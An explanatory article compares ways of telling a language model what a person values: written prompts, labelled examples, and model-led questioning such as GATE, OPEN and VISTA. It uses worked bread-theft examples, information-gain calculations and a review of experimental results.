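# Questioning people about their values compared with written prompts and examples as ways to specify AI values

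## What are the ways to tell an AI system what a person values?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail that another person or a machine can act on it. Software engineers do it when they interview clients, and market researchers do it when they run surveys. It has mattered more in artificial intelligence since the arrival of language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to writing with writing. One model may serve millions of people who differ in what they like to read and in what they think is right and wrong. A person who wants the model to act on their own values can write a description of them, judge example cases, or answer questions from the system.

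Until recently, most machine learning relied on examples that people labelled and engineers then used to train a model. Written instructions became workable once language models could follow them. An even newer method is to have the model ask the person questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with the older ones in controlled experiments and provides a framework that covers them all.

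A specification is whatever a person supplies to tell a system what they want, whether a written text, a set of labelled cases or a record of questions and answers. The predictor is the model that reads the specification and estimates what the person would say about new cases. To check the predictor, researchers hold back some cases, called test cases, from the elicitation and compare the predictor's estimates with the person's verdicts on them. Li and colleagues treat every person's preferences as a separate task. Recommending articles to Pat is a different task from recommending the same articles to Avery, because the right answers differ.

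### The two-way grid

Li and colleagues classify the methods in two ways. A method is passive if the person gives the whole specification at once, and interactive if each request can depend on the person's earlier replies. It is example-based if the person only judges cases, and free-form if they can use their own words.

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based | Supervised learning from labelled examples | Active learning |
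| Free-form | User-written prompt | Generative active task elicitation (GATE) |

In supervised learning, a person judges a number of cases, and a standard algorithm fits a predictor to these labelled examples. This broad category includes people's ratings of chatbot answers, and their choices between two answers, when a company uses those judgements to train its model.

Active learning also uses labelled examples, but an algorithm chooses which case the person should label next, to make each label as informative as possible. Somebody first has to assemble a fixed pool of unlabelled cases. Li and colleagues tested active learning only on news, because news articles are easy to collect, unlike moral dilemmas about one narrow subject. Their version took articles in rotation from 15 clusters of similar ones. It was a weak example of an interactive method, because the person's answers did not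 affect which article came next.

In a user-written prompt, a person describes their own preferences without help. An existing language model, with no further training, receives this description along with each new case and predicts what the person would prefer.

The remaining cell is free-form and interactive. Human interviewers have always worked this way, but Li and colleagues found no machine method that did, so they proposed GATE, in which a language model writes questions or invents cases based on the person's earlier answers. GATE is not sharply distinct from active learning. In one variant, the model only invents cases for the person to judge, which feels much like labelling, except that it needs no pool of existing examples and the person may add an explanation.

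Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize both rows of the grid in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that choices and labels mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. Text can include reasons, but a prompt or policy document comes with no agreed account of what a value is or how to apply it in a new situation. They also point out that choosing good questions requires some theory of value. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, and an interviewer who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know to ask about conflicts between truth and kindness. In GATE, that prior knowledge has to come from the language model.

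### Task ambiguity

Whatever the method, a specification nearly always fits more than one set of preferences. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, define task ambiguity as instructions or labelled examples being consistent with more than one task. They distinguish it from ambiguity in the input. Someone asked whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" has a clear task, but the sentence lacks the information to answer. With task ambiguity, the input may be clear, but what the person wants done with it is not. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reader who asks for articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve.

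The moral experiments of Li and colleagues are only about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. To illustrate, suppose four people each hold a simple rule. Anna thinks it is never right. Boris thinks it is right only to save a life. Carmen thinks it is right when the person taking the bread is in need and the owner is not harmed. David thinks it is right whenever nobody is noticeably harmed. Their verdicts on four cases are as follows.

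| Case | Anna: never | Boris: only to save a life | Carmen: need, and no harm to the owner | David: no noticeable harm to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starving person takes a loaf that a large shop will not miss | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A starving person takes the last loaf of a poor baker | No | Yes | No | No |
| A parent short of food, with nobody's life at risk, takes a loaf that a large shop will not miss | No | No | Yes | Yes |
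| A well-fed person with money takes a loaf that a large shop will not miss | No | No | No | Yes |

A system that does not know whom it is dealing with asks about the starving person and the large shop, and gets a "yes". This rules out only Anna's rule. Asking about a hundred more cases of the same kind would not help, because Boris, Carmen and David would say "yes" to all of them. Need and harmlessness always occur together in these cases. According to Tamkin and colleagues, more examples single out the feature that matters only if the features are sufficiently decorrelated, which here means that some cases must have the need without the harmlessness, or the harmlessness without the need. Two such cases are enough to tell the remaining three people apart. The parent short of food separates Boris from the other two, and if the answer is "yes", the well-fed person then separates Carmen from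 David.

This mistake is easy to make. In their instructions to the language model, Li and colleagues gave a sample of a good test question about bread, which asked whether theft is ethical "if you are starving to death and the bread would otherwise go to waste". It has the same flaw, because a "yes" does not rule out Boris, Carmen or David. The model's own questions were often better. The transcripts in the preprint of the same paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) include one about someone who can afford the bread but finds the store closed. The participant answered "no" because breaking in would damage the store. A "no" alone would have fitted all four rules, but the reason points towards a rule about harm.

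Written descriptions have the same problem. Boris might write "Taking bread is fine if someone really needs it" with starvation in mind, and Carmen might write the same sentence if it did not occur to her to mention the owner. A predictor given only this sentence cannot settle the case of the parent short of food. Four rules are also far too few. None of them covers motive, for example, but another participant, asked about a large corporation that would not notice the loss, did not object to stealing to feed a family but did object to stealing for revenge on the company.

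*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea using sets. H is the set of everything that satisfies the stated requirements, and H\* is the set of everything the person would accept. The statement is ambiguous when H contains all of H\* and more. After the first "yes" about the bread, H consists of Boris's, Carmen's and David's rules, but Carmen's H\* contains only her own. Each further answer removes members of H until, ideally, only H\* remains. This assumes that people answer truthfully. Kobalczyk and colleagues set aside mistakes and "I don't know" as random noise. That is easier to accept for the software problems in their experiments than for moral questions, where a person may not have a settled view to report.

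An AI system can resolve ambiguity without asking anything by filling the gaps with what most people would want. Training on the ratings of many users does roughly this. If most people share Carmen's rule, a predictor that assumes it for everyone will do well on average. For Boris, it will be wrong in two of the four cases, the poor baker and the parent. Kobalczyk and colleagues make the general point that this approach fails the people whose intentions differ from the average, and they consider the failure especially serious where a wrong guess is dangerous, as in medicine.

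### Effort against accuracy

If asking were free, the best method would be to ask about everything. Li and colleagues therefore judge a method by two quantities together, and state that a good method makes the following as small as possible:

E [ α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s)) ]

Here s is the specification, and C(s) is the effort it took the person, which one might measure in minutes or in words typed. The function f takes a case and returns the person's own answer, and f̂(s) is the predictor that results from the specification. A is the distance between the two, measured as the average gap between the predictor's answer and the person's across the cases. The weights α and β express how much one cares about effort and about accuracy. E is the expected value, an average over the people who might use the system and over the specifications that the method might produce with each of them. The preprint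 called A a measure of alignment, which is confusing because A is meant to be minimised; the later version calls it a distance.

In Boris's example, let "yes" count as 1 and "no" as 0. If the predictor has settled on Carmen's rule after one question, it disagrees with Boris on two of the four cases, so A is 0.5. One more question, about the parent short of food, would leave only Boris's rule and reduce A to 0. If C counts minutes and the question takes half a minute, asking it adds 0.5α to the total and subtracts 0.5β, so it is worth asking whenever β is larger than α.

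Both quantities depend on choices that the formula doesn't specify. Counting typed words favours a method that asks for "yes" or "no", even if the person spends a long time reading the questions. The distance is only as informative as the test cases used to measure it. If every case had a starving person and a large shop, a predictor with Carmen's rule would match Boris perfectly. Li and colleagues wrote their 28 bread cases by hand and varied them by drawing on a range of moral philosophies, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

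Li and colleagues gave each participant up to five minutes, which held the participant's effort roughly fixed, and compared how well the predictors did instead of trying to minimise the whole expression. Their predictor gives a probability rather than a plain "yes" or "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person says "yes", the distance is 0.2. The paper reports the 0.8 as p(correct), the probability that the predictor gives to the answer the person chose.

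### Predicting values and endorsing them

Even if the questioning goes perfectly and the predictor reproduces David's verdict on every case, the system has only learned something about David. Better prediction will not settle whether the system ought to act on his rule, for instance when it watches the cameras in the large shop.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical question, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative question, which values to encode. Gabriel argues that data about people's choices and beliefs cannot answer the normative question alone, because people could be mistaken in what they do and believe. Choosing whose data to use, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical, is also a moral decision.

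More recently, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test the moral abilities of language models. One problem is to predict the judgements that a given population would make. Another is to derive a judgement correctly from the principles of a moral theory, with a valid justification. They treat success at the two as independent, because a model can match people's judgements without making a valid argument, and can argue validly from a theory to a verdict that most people reject. Even a valid derivation doesn't show that the theory is right.

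Developers already treat collecting people's views and choosing a model's values as separate steps. In August 2025, OpenAI described gathering input from over 1,000 people, turning it into guidelines, and reviewing these internally before changing its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document describing the values it wants the model to have. Like a prompt, the constitution is a written specification, but it is meant to set out how the model should act with everyone, so no one would test it by checking whether it predicts a particular user's opinions.

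Elicitation still matters to the normative question. Gabriel thinks the aim should be fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and finding such principles probably requires knowing what people think. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) moves further from individual preference, arguing that a system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. On that view, David's opinion would be one input to the negotiation over what a shop's system may do.

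Li and colleagues do not endorse aligning systems with every human preference. They call their moral domain "very simplistic" and advise designers of public systems to consider safeguards against letting just anyone specify moral judgements. They instruct the predictor to estimate whether a particular user would believe the theft to be ethical, so it would get full marks for matching either David or Anna on all 28 bread cases.

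## How does a language model question a person, and how can it choose the next question?

Li and colleagues built generative active task elicitation (GATE) using only written instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, without training the model further. GPT-4 both asked the questions and acted as the predictor.

### The GATE loop

Every session goes through the same steps.

1. The researchers supply a domain description, which states what the model should find out. In the moral experiments, this was when the person would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread.
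2. The program adds the transcript so far, meaning every earlier question and answer, and asks the model for the question that will reveal the most beyond what the transcript already covers. The question should address a new aspect, should not ask for too much at once and should avoid unexplained jargon.
3. The person answers in their own words, at whatever length they like. They may decline a question, but they cannot usefully ask one, because the program does not reply.
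4. The program adds the answer to the transcript and returns to step 2, until five minutes have passed.
5. The predictor receives the whole transcript together with one test case, and gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the person would say "yes". It does this separately for each test case.

The predictor receives the transcript as its whole specification, without a summary or scores, so it has to work out which remarks bear on a new case. In the moral experiments, its instructions describe the transcript as coming from someone with "a particular ethical code", which assumes the participant has one. Li and colleagues ask for a probability because, in pilot tests, the model tended to give the same answer to every test case when they asked for a plain "yes" or "no".

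The model can invent a case for the person to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open-ended question. The preprint by Li and colleagues contains real exchanges for each type of question, shortened here.

| Type | Question about the bread | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generated case | Is it ethical to take a loaf from a large corporation that would not notice, if you are in no immediate physical need but have a family to feed? | Probably no problem if it is for the family, but a problem if it is to get back at the corporation |
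| Yes-or-no | Is it ethical to steal a loaf to feed a starving child? | Yes, because it helps a child in need |
| Open-ended | How do circumstances such as extreme hunger or poverty affect the ethics of stealing a loaf? | Stealing is wrong, but stealing bread to survive is not immoral |

A case generated by the model is concrete and may raise a situation the person had never thought about, but it covers only that situation. Yes-or-no questions can be more general and are still easy to answer. Open-ended questions can bring out the most general views, but they can be too broad or too hard to answer.

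The open-ended exchange in the table shows this weakness. Of the four bread rules, the answer excludes only Anna's, that stealing is never right, since Boris, Carmen and David could all have given it. A useful next question would have been about harm to the owner, but the model asked about the role of social systems in driving people to steal. This followed its instruction to cover a new aspect each time, but did not help distinguish the three remaining rules. The yes-or-no exchange went better. After asking about the starving child, the model asked about the buyer who finds the store closed, a case that removes the need but keeps the theft.

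### Where prompted questioning goes wrong

Li and colleagues first let people talk freely with the model. It repeated itself, became incoherent, or strayed from the task to follow the person's latest remark. Limiting the model to one type of question reduced these problems.

A language model can stay on one topic too long even when its prompt tells it to go for breadth rather than depth. Li and colleagues repeated part of the news experiment, whose prompt includes that instruction, with Mixtral, an openly available model. One participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked related questions about emergency planning, food storage and water purification. It was still on the subject more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, for instance in a post-apocalyptic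 scenario. Even so, Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4 overall, so this habit may have reduced accuracy less than the transcript suggests.

GPT-4 had a milder form of the same fault. In a later study of news preferences, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) collected comments from people who had answered GPT-4's open-ended questions. One said that it kept asking exactly the same question. Another felt that it had ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The transcripts supported both complaints.

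### Expected information gain

The GATE prompt asks for the most informative question, but nothing in the procedure measures how informative a question is. Statisticians have had a way to do this since the 1950s. They start with a list of possibilities and a probability for each, and measure the uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Entropy is a sum over the possibilities, measured in bits. If Anna's, Boris's, Carmen's and David's rules are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no answers are enough to find the right rule if each answer halves the list.

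An answer reduces the entropy by some amount, but the system has to choose its question before it knows the answer. It therefore takes an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Handa and colleagues write this as

EIG(q) = E [ H(θ) − H(θ | y, q) ]

where q is the question, y is the answer and θ is whatever the system wants to know about the person. EIG stands for expected information gain.

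Take the starving person and the large shop. Three of the four rules say "yes", so the probability of a "yes" is 3/4. It would leave three rules, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the gain would be about 0.42 bits. A "no" has a probability of 1/4 and would leave only Anna's rule, a gain of 2 bits. The expected gain is 3/4 × 0.42 + 1/4 × 2, which comes to 0.81 bits. The same calculation for all four cases gives this:

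| Case | Who says "yes" | Gain from "yes" | Gain from "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starving person, large shop | Boris, Carmen, David | 0.42 bits | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Starving person, poor baker | Boris | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Parent short of food, no life at risk, large shop | Carmen, David | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Well-fed person, large shop | David | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |

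The best first question is about the parent. If the answer is "no", asking about the starving person and the large shop separates Anna from Boris. If it is "yes", asking about the well-fed person separates Carmen from David. Two questions are therefore always enough. A system that starts with the starving person and the large shop needs one question for Anna, two for Boris and three for Carmen or David, an average of 2.25.

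The best first question depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose that half of all people hold Anna's rule and the rest are evenly divided among the other three. The questions about the starving person and the large shop are now each equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no", so each has an expected gain of 1 bit. The expected gain from the question about the parent falls to 0.92 bits, so it is no longer the best first question.

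People also make mistakes, or answer a moral question differently on different days. If the four rules are again equally likely, and a person gives the wrong answer for their own rule one time in ten, the question about the parent gives only 0.53 bits of information. Asking it a second time then gives some further information, which it wouldn't if answers were perfectly reliable.

### OPEN

This calculation requires a list of possibilities, but nobody has a list of all the rules a person might hold about bread. A language model can suggest what might matter but does not reliably keep track of what it has learned, so Handa and colleagues split the work in their system, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language). GPT-4 suggests what might matter and words the questions, while a small statistical model keeps track of the answers and chooses what to ask next.

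OPEN first asks GPT-4 to list ten topics that might affect which news articles people choose to read, such as politics, technology, health, sport and food, and to rank them by importance. The system describes a reader by giving each topic a weight, which is positive if the reader likes the topic and negative if they avoid it. Before the first question, the range of possible values for each weight is centred on zero and is wider for the topics that GPT-4 ranked higher.

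Each question offers two articles with two features each. An article's score is the sum of the reader's weights for its features, and the probability that the reader chooses article A over article B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose a reader has a weight of 1.5 for science, 0.5 for food, 0.5 for politics and −0.5 for sport. An article on the science of food scores 2 and an article on the politics of sport scores 0, so the reader has a probability of about 0.88 of choosing the first. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5. The formula allows for readers who do not always pick the article that suits them best.

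Ten features make 45 pairs and 990 ways to compare one pair with another. OPEN computes the expected information gain of the possible comparisons and picks the one with the highest gain. GPT-4 then puts that comparison into words and writes a sample article for each side, so the person sees two plausible headlines rather than a list of features.

An exact update of the ten weights after each answer would be too hard to compute, so OPEN approximates it with a particle filter. The filter keeps a collection of imaginary readers, each with their own ten weights. When the real person chooses an article, the imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice count for more and the others count for less. OPEN then draws a new collection that resembles the readers who count for more. To predict which of two real articles the person would choose, OPEN has GPT-4 rate both on the ten features,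 then averages the Bradley-Terry probabilities over the imaginary readers.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each of six conditions. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 test pairs. The score was the improvement in accuracy since before the first answer, summed over the session, so methods that learned quickly scored higher.

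OPEN made better predictions from answers to its own questions than from answers to GPT-4's pairwise questions, although GPT-4 had the same ten features. OPEN also predicted better than GPT-4 when both used the same answers to OPEN's questions. In another condition, participants had to interpret the raw feature lists without GPT-4's wording. The results were significantly worse, and one participant wrote of being "thoroughly confused".

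When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise questions, including those OPEN had chosen for their expected information gain. This is unsurprising because a choice between two articles carries at most one bit, while someone who explains what they read and why can reveal several preferences in one sentence. Complete OPEN, with its own questions and its own predictor, still did better than GPT-4 with open-ended questions. But OPEN's predictor cannot read free-form answers, so Handa and colleagues could not test it on the open-ended transcripts. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 made poor use of a series of pairwise choices, not that pairwise questions are better than open-ended ones. Handa and colleagues suggest combining open-ended questions with OPEN's method of tracking a person's preferences.

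The system has been tried only on news, and its ten features stay fixed throughout. If GPT-4 leaves out a feature that matters to the reader, no question will recover it. Adding up weights also assumes that a feature counts for the same amount whatever else is present. That assumption may be good enough for article topics, but it might not suit the participant who excused stealing from a corporation to feed a family, though not for revenge.

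### Questions for finding one good item

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) also combines a language model with explicit probabilities, but its system, PEBOL, only looks for the items a person will like best, such as a film for tonight. It doesn't need to know how the person feels about the rest.

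PEBOL keeps a separate estimate of how much the person would like each item. At each turn, it selects one item based on both how promising the item looks and how uncertain its estimate is, and a language model writes a question from the item's description. The person can answer a question such as "Want to watch a children's movie?" without having to rate an unfamiliar film. If they say "yes", a second, smaller language model judges how well each film's description fits the answer, which raises the estimate for *The Lion King* and lowers the one for *Titanic*.

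Each item starts with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike, so its estimate is 0.5. If the smaller model gives *The Lion King* a 0.9 probability of fitting, the film gains 0.9 of a like and 0.1 of a dislike, and its estimate rises to 1.9/3, or 0.63.

The researchers compared PEBOL with language models that ran the whole conversation themselves, using only simulated users. In one example, GPT-3.5 followed up a positive answer with a narrower question on the same point, then asked that question again. After ten turns, PEBOL scored up to 0.27 and the best of the unaided models scored 0.17. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first suitable item, counting as zero when none is in the top ten. A system that always ranked the first suitable item fourth would score 0.25.

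PEBOL's aim would be a poor fit for moral judgements. A film recommender can stop asking about horror films once it has found a comedy the person will enjoy, but a system that acts on Carmen's rule has to learn what she would forbid as well as what she would allow.

### Training a model to ask

OPEN and PEBOL add extra calculations around an ordinary language model. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model itself to ask better clarifying questions. The name combines GATE with STaR, an earlier technique that improves a model's reasoning by training it on reasoning it produced itself.

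The main difficulty is that there is no list of correct questions to train on. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) summarises a method by Zhang and colleagues that gets around this by simulating the rest of the conversation. A synthetic user answers each candidate question, and the question's score depends on whether the model's final answer is right. Training then shifts the model towards higher-scoring questions and towards asking only when necessary. *Let Me Clarify* also mentions a data-efficient way to teach a model to recognise ambiguity, and a technique borrowed from image-generating diffusion models that trains a model to uncover preferences step by step. It notes that models still seldom ask for clarification in practice.

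An informative question is of little use if the person can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore trains a model to ask questions that are both informative and answerable, in software tasks. The paper first measured how much each kind of missing information contributed to finishing a task, then studied what makes a question answerable. Good questions refer to evidence, ask for something specific, are narrow and lead to a usable answer. A model of 8 billion parameters trained on both criteria matched GPT-5, a much more capable general model, while asking 41% fewer questions. But it asks all its questions in a single round, so later ones can't build on earlier answers, and the judge was a language model.

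These results are hard to apply to moral values. Training has a fairly clear target when the task is to write a program, because the finished program either works or doesn't. For Carmen's values, the only target is her own verdicts on new cases, and a simulated user may not reproduce those well.

### Choosing from a survey and knowing when to stop

The five-minute limit in the experiments with GATE and OPEN was arbitrary. Some people will have said everything useful after two minutes, and others will need more than ten. People also answer long questionnaires less carefully as they get tired. A system that stops at the right point for each person can therefore collect better data as well as save time.

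In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) chose questions by how much information they would give about written preference criteria, but asked a fixed number of them. For comparison, they prompted a language model to ask about a person's preferences for how information is presented, one at a time, with answers on a scale such as 1 to 5. The model had to omit from the final profile any preference it had no evidence for.

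*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) lets the number vary. The researchers used answers that people in the United States and Britain had already given to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics, ethics and immigration. Each person had answered about 130 questions, which the researchers rewrote as choices between statements. From 3,956 of these people, VISTA learned to summarise a person's answers as 32 numbers with a range of uncertainty around them. A change in these numbers changes its predictions for all the other questions, so an answer about religion can also inform a prediction about science.

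VISTA chooses questions by a variant called expected predictive information gain, which counts only what an answer would reveal about the answers the system will later have to predict. Suppose only Carmen's and David's rules remain. Asking about the well-fed person would gain 1 bit by the ordinary measure. But if the system will only ever deal with starving people, the two rules agree on every case it will face, so the question would gain nothing by the predictive measure.

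After each answer, VISTA updates the 32 numbers and scores the remaining questions again. It stops when the highest remaining score is below a set fraction of the first question's score. The researchers fitted this fraction on other respondents.

On the World Values Survey, asking one question gave 43.5% of the improvement that comes from knowing all of a person's answers, and asking two gave 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement. Standard adaptive testing places each person on a single scale, which is a poor summary of their views on religion, science and immigration together. It stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the improvement, and reached 42.2% with the best of five stopping thresholds.

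VISTA's accuracy was 1.65 percentage points higher than that of the best version of adaptive testing. If both percentages refer to the same total, the full questionnaire adds only about three points of accuracy, so 93.5% of that improvement is a small gain. VISTA did less well on a smaller American survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, where it asked a quarter of the available questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement. Adaptive testing did about as well on that survey, using nearly its whole allowance of ten questions.

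VISTA also has an easier task than GATE because it picks from a fixed list of survey questions and does not have to write any. Its respondents had completed the survey beforehand, so nobody answered the questions in the order VISTA chose. Xu and colleagues say it remains open whether values inferred this way would guide a model well on concrete dilemmas, and they point out that general moral values are weak predictors of everyday behaviour.

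### When a question is worth its cost

VISTA stops when the remaining questions would add little information, but it does not weigh that information against the person's time. In the formula of Li and colleagues, a question is worth asking only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the effort it requires. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out the consequences of this rule in a simple mathematical model.

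Each person has n yes-or-no preferences that the system does not know. People belong to one of two groups. One group starts with "no" on everything and the other with "yes" on everything, and then each preference flips with probability p, independently of the others. The system knows the sizes of the groups and the value of p. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the benefit to the person is

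U = n − k − B

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose the groups are equally large and there are ten preferences. Without any questions, the system gets half of them right on average, for a benefit of 5. With one question, it can guess that the other nine preferences match the answer. If p is 0.1, each guess is right with probability 0.82, and the average benefit rises to 7.4. If p is 0.4, the probability is only 0.52 and the average benefit falls to 4.7, so the question is not worth asking. With ten preferences, one question is worth asking only if p is below one third, because otherwise the answer reveals too little about the other preferences.

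When groups differ in size, maximising the average benefit can be unfair to the minority. Suppose there are six preferences, no flips, and 90% of people are in the majority group. If the system asks nothing and assumes that everyone belongs to the majority, the majority get a benefit of 6 and the minority get 0, since they get nothing they want. The average is 5.4. Asking each person one question would identify their group but give everyone 5, so a system that maximises the average will not ask. Kobalczyk and colleagues had warned about filling gaps with average preferences, and here the system does so even though it could have asked.

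Park and colleagues therefore also consider measures of welfare that give extra weight to people who do badly. With a moderate amount of extra weight, asking more questions can become best. With an extreme amount, asking none is best as long as p is above zero, because there will always be some unusual person for whom every guess is wrong, and questions only add to the burden. Asking about everything would treat everyone the same, but it would leave them all with zero benefit.

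The last result depends on penalizing a question as heavily as a mistake. Park and colleagues also used data on 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They tried to identify each person's top two, and penalized each question 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. As they gave more weight to the people who did badly, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten, and did not fall afterward.

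The model assumes that every question takes the same effort for every person, and that people know their own preferences and can report them. Both assumptions may fail in the bread cases. Anna can answer all of them in seconds. Someone who has never considered whether a shop's wealth matters may need much longer, and may be less certain than they appear in the transcript.

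## Does questioning predict a person's judgements better than prompts or examples?

Li and colleagues compared GATE with the older methods in an experiment with 388 people. Each person spent up to five minutes specifying their preferences by one method, then judged a fixed set of test cases. GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from the specification. Open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than the older methods for news articles and email addresses. For the ethics of stealing bread, open-ended questions did about as well as written prompts, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference.

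### Participants and groups

Li and colleagues registered their experiment and analysis plans in advance. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and added computer science students from American universities for the email domain. Participants earned an average of $12 an hour. Each participant used one method in one domain, so every comparison is between different people.

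| Method | Articles | Bread | Email addresses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling randomly chosen articles | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| Labelling articles chosen by active learning | 31 | – | – | 31 |
| Writing a prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 | 86 |
| GATE: labelling cases that GPT-4 invents | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| GATE: yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 | 80 |
| GATE: open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 | 81 |
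| Total | 183 | 121 | 84 | 388 |

Everyone in a domain judged the same test cases. In the article domain, people said whether they would like to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles, based on the website, the title and a one-paragraph description. In the moral domain, they said whether stealing the bread was permissible in each of 28 situations written by Li and colleagues. In the email domain, they said whether each of 54 strings of text looked like a reasonably well-formed address. Li and colleagues wrote those strings to cover unusual cases in the technical standard, such as special characters and foreign letters. They included this domain because a designer may want to know what someone already believes about a subject, for example before teaching it. The email domain therefore tests how well a method learns a person's intuitions, but hardly tests how well it learns their values.

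The people who wrote prompts also had up to five minutes. Li and colleagues asked them to give as much detail as possible, so that a reader could make judgements close to the writer's. All participants knew that test cases would follow, and they could look back at what they had written while judging those cases. They were told to follow their intuition wherever it conflicted with their earlier answers, but the researchers had no way to check that they did. Anyone who followed their earlier answers instead would have been easier to predict.

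The June 2023 version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, made the predictions for every group. For the two groups that labelled articles, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the labelled articles instead of training a separate predictor on them.

### How the scoring rewards speed

The main measure starts from p(correct), the probability that the predictor gives to the answer the person chose. For example, Boris thinks stealing bread is right only to save a life. Without any information about him, GPT-4 can still base its predictions on what people usually think. When it is given his rule, its probabilities of a "yes" might change as follows (the numbers are invented).

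| Case | Boris's verdict | "Yes" before | p(correct) before | "Yes" after | p(correct) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starving person, large shop | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Starving person, poor baker | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Parent short of food, large shop | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Well-fed person, large shop | No | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | | 0.625 | | 0.85 |

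The specification raised p(correct) by 0.225, to 0.85. Li and colleagues score the gain rather than the final value because GPT-4 would have reached 0.625 by guessing. The case of the well-fed person, for instance, adds nothing to the gain, because GPT-4 does equally well on it without the specification.

The score is the area under a curve of average gain against time, with the gain calculated after every minute. Suppose two methods both end with a gain of 0.10, but one gets there within the first minute and the other gains 0.02 in each of the five minutes. The areas are 0.45 and 0.25, so the faster method scores nearly twice as high, although the two predictors are equally good at the end. This scoring makes sense for a news recommender, whose users may give up after a minute or two. It makes less sense for someone who is willing to spend the full five minutes to have their moral views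 represented correctly.

In the preprint, Li and colleagues count only the person's own time, subtracting the time spent waiting for the language model. Some curves therefore end before five minutes, and the researchers extend the last value of those curves to the five-minute mark.

### Results in the three domains

Li and colleagues used permutation tests to decide whether a difference was statistically significant. Such a test shuffles people between two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. They treated a difference as significant if that happened less than 5% of the time.

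| Domain | Older methods tested | Open-ended questions against these methods | GATE variants significantly better than no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Prompts, random labels, active learning | Significantly better than all three | All three |
| Bread | Prompts | No significant difference | All three |
| Email addresses | Prompts | Significantly better | Only labelling invented cases |

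The article result is the strongest, since open-ended questions beat three different methods and each group had about 30 people. But the comparison with labelled examples may overstate the advantage of questions. GPT-4 made poor use of pairwise choices in the study of OPEN by Handa and colleagues. If it also makes poor use of yes-or-no labels, part of the gap comes from GPT-4 rather than from the information in the labels. The labelled articles also came from a Microsoft collection of 160,000 news items, whereas Li and colleagues gathered the test articles separately from popular newspapers and magazines. The recommender might do better if it learned from labels on the same kind of article it had to recommend.

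In the email domain, user-written prompts were a weak baseline for open-ended questions, because they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. That difference may be due to chance, but Li and colleagues also found people whose descriptions did not match their own verdicts. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu. A model that relied on this description would get that verdict wrong. The gain from open-ended questions over no information was not significant either. The email result is therefore good evidence that a written description of email formats can mislead a model, but weaker evidence that open-ended questions improve its predictions much.

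For the bread cases, all three kinds of GATE significantly improved on GPT-4's guesses, so the model learned something about people's moral views from the questioning. But it learned about as much from a paragraph the person wrote unaided as from their answers to open-ended questions. In the preprint, Li and colleagues add that yes-or-no questions scored higher than prompts in every domain, but that they had too few participants to tell whether the difference in the moral domain was real.

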